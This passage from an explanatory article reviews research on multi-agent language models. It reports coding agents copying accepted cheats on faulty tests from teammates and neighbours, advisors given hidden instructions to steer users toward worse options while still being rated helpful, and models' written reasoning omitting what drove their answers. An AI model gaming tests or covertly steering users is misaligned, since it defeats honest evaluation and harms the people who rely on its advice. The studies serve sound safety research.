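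One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models or other settings. As Vaid notes, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### Neighbours in a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

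This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid chose where the first cheater stood but not where later ones appeared. Cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds, when agents had also seen more honest code fail. Seeing honest code fail can lead agents to cheat even without cheating neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

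Whether agents cheated also depended on the problem. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheaters. If the 44% and 2% figures combine both problems, part of the gap between them comes from agents being more likely to cheat on one problem than on the other.

The first-round results support the same conclusion. In that round, 11% of the agents that Vaid had not planted cheated, or about 21 of the 191 in each network. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of these agents were not next to it. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had.

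The networks show that cheating can keep growing without labels and with only one planted source. In a controlled comparison, cheating reached 12% when the honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they did not. But agents in the same network affect each other, so the evidence for that difference comes from a few networks rather than thousands of independent agents.

### Information that only the group holds

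Some information comes only from several agents together, as with the alarm that sounds when two agents' choices differ. Transfer entropy can't separate it from what one agent contributes alone, but partial information decomposition tries to. It divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Redundancy (Red) is information that either source provides on its own. If two messengers both report the same coin toss correctly, they have 1 bit of redundancy about it. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) comes from only one source. Synergy (Syn) is information available only from both sources together, like the 1 bit about the alarm.

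Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for these four unknowns: the one above, I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁, and I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂. Someone has to define one of the parts before the others follow. A common choice is

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

For the alarm, both terms are zero, so the formula correctly gives zero redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. But it gives the wrong answer when two agents toss separate coins and Y is the pair of results. Each agent provides 1 bit about Y, and together they provide 2. The formula gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, but both should be zero because the agents have entirely different information and each contributes its part alone.

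*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied information decomposition to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't see each other's guesses or the size of the group, and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". Agents that all react in the same way overshoot. For example, if the sum is 5 too low and all ten raise their guesses by 1, the sum becomes 5 too high. Some agents have to adjust more than others for the group to succeed.

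Riedl tested three prompts, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave every agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

One of Riedl's tests measures how well two agents' current guesses predict their next pair of guesses, and how much of that prediction is synergy. As the two coins show, the synergy score can be positive without any coordination if each agent independently keeps repeating its own moves. This can happen even with Riedl's main definition of redundancy. Riedl compared the scores with those from scrambled records, including some in which each agent's sequence was intact but shifted in time relative to the others. False synergy from repetition would also appear in these shifted records.

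Synergy exceeded these comparisons under all three prompts, but it was not obvious in individual groups. In a second test, Riedl checked whether a group's total error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined the groups, which suggests a slight tendency across many groups.

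The prompts had clearer effects on how the agents organized themselves. Personas made agents differ more consistently from one another, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. The guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's later error only when the agents had that instruction. The best pair predicted it about as well as all three, so the added organization came mostly from alignment between pairs of agents.

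However, the prompts didn't significantly change how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both different roles and a shared aim. The evidence that the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Because Riedl assigned the prompts, the differences in results between prompts are effects of the prompts. The synergy scores measure prediction, and Riedl does not claim that they show which agent causes what. The agents never exchanged messages, so they could affect one another only through the feedback given to the whole group.

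Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose also using the method to test whether a team's behaviour is emergent. Researchers often call behaviour "emergent" when it seems more than the sum of its parts, without defining what would count against the claim. Under this proposal, behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Ten copies of a model that always give the same answer would fail the test, however good the answer is.

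The test makes such claims easier to dispute, but it still needs an agreed definition of redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas accept that no single definition suits every purpose. The number of parts also grows so fast that the full calculation becomes impractical with six or more sources, which is why Riedl worked with pairs and triplets. The synergy criterion is also easy to meet. Two coins and an alarm have synergy, so a team that has it isn't necessarily sophisticated and may not even outperform one agent.

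### Rewarding language models for influence

A team can also fail because one member has too little influence. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, an existing method in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns at a mathematics problem. Both use the same model with different instructions, and training rewards them only for the final answer. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly left its turns blank or repeated the plan, and its influence on the next step fell almost to zero.

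Zhang and colleagues traced part of this to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn solution earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter one counts three times as much, other things being equal. Lazy solutions tend to be short, so training favours them.

They removed the division and added a reward for influence. For each step s, they delete s from the conversation and compare the probability of the step that followed:

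log p(next step without s) − log p(next step with s)

Each attempt contains only one continuation, whose exact wording could distort the result. The method therefore averages the value over similar steps from other attempts. The paper calls this "Shapley-inspired" because, like the Shapley value behind Intended Cooperation Values, it averages a contribution over many contexts, though not over every possible one.

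If deleting a step reduces the probability of the next step from 0.5 to 0.125, the formula gives −2 bits. A step that makes the next one more likely therefore gets a negative score, so the sign of this term's weight determines whether training encourages or discourages such steps.

A third change lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when doing so makes a correct final answer more likely. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

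| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| All three changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents did worse than one with ReMA, but better by 3.3 and 4.4 points with the three changes. To isolate the effect of the influence term, Zhang and colleagues retrained the smaller model without it, and its average score on four benchmarks fell from 50.0% to 43.6%. Two of those benchmarks have only a few dozen problems, so the drop from 52.3% to 45.3% on the much larger OlympiadBench is more convincing.

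Like the social influence reward, the influence term doesn't distinguish a useful step from a misleading one that the other agent follows. The reward for correct answers has to make that distinction, which is easier in mathematics than in tasks with no clear right answer.

### An agent's lean and its user's choice

Many decisions in professional work have no clear right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts make such decisions themselves when an AI agent helps them. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and recommend a policy. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic.

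The analysts had to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory programme. This involved four choices between defensible methods. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions also told the agent to stay honest and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

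The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions. Without any influence, the expected rate would be 50%, because the coin flip set the agent's side regardless of the options' merits. The agent's lean therefore changed the probability of choosing an option by about 72 percentage points. If the effect was equally strong for both options, the lean carried 0.42 bits of information about the analyst's choice, compared with 0.53 bits for the follower that copies a coin-tossing leader nine times out of ten.

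Its estimated effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, is less certain and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices may have shaped the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The trial is small, with one task and one agent, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points is too large to be explained by these limits, though it might be smaller in analysts' own work, where they know the subject and face the consequences. The result shows that a different coin flip would often have led the same kind of expert to a different analysis. Since both options were always defensible, this doesn't mean the analysts made mistakes.

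### Why asking people isn't enough

Afterwards, the analysts' memories of their decisions were mostly accurate. More than half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

This doesn't prove that the other 85% were unaware of its influence. People asked to justify a method usually give reasons for it rather than explain how they came to prefer it. An analyst persuaded by a good argument could sincerely repeat it as their own view. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. In either case, a reviewer who read only the justifications would miss most of the agent's influence.

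People can also overlook influence that harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had one best option, and some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. Those advisors multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. Yet 76% to 87% of their users called them helpful, depending on the advisor and the type of decision.

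Language models' explanations of their own behavior call for similar caution. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it as accepted. Vaid treats the experiments that changed the label as better evidence than these explanations, because a model's written reasoning can omit what affected its answer.

Analysts in the trial had even less information than Vaid did. Each analyst's agent favoured one side of a decision, and none of the analysts could know what they would have chosen if it had favoured the other. The researchers could detect the influence only by comparing analysts whose agents had argued for opposite sides.
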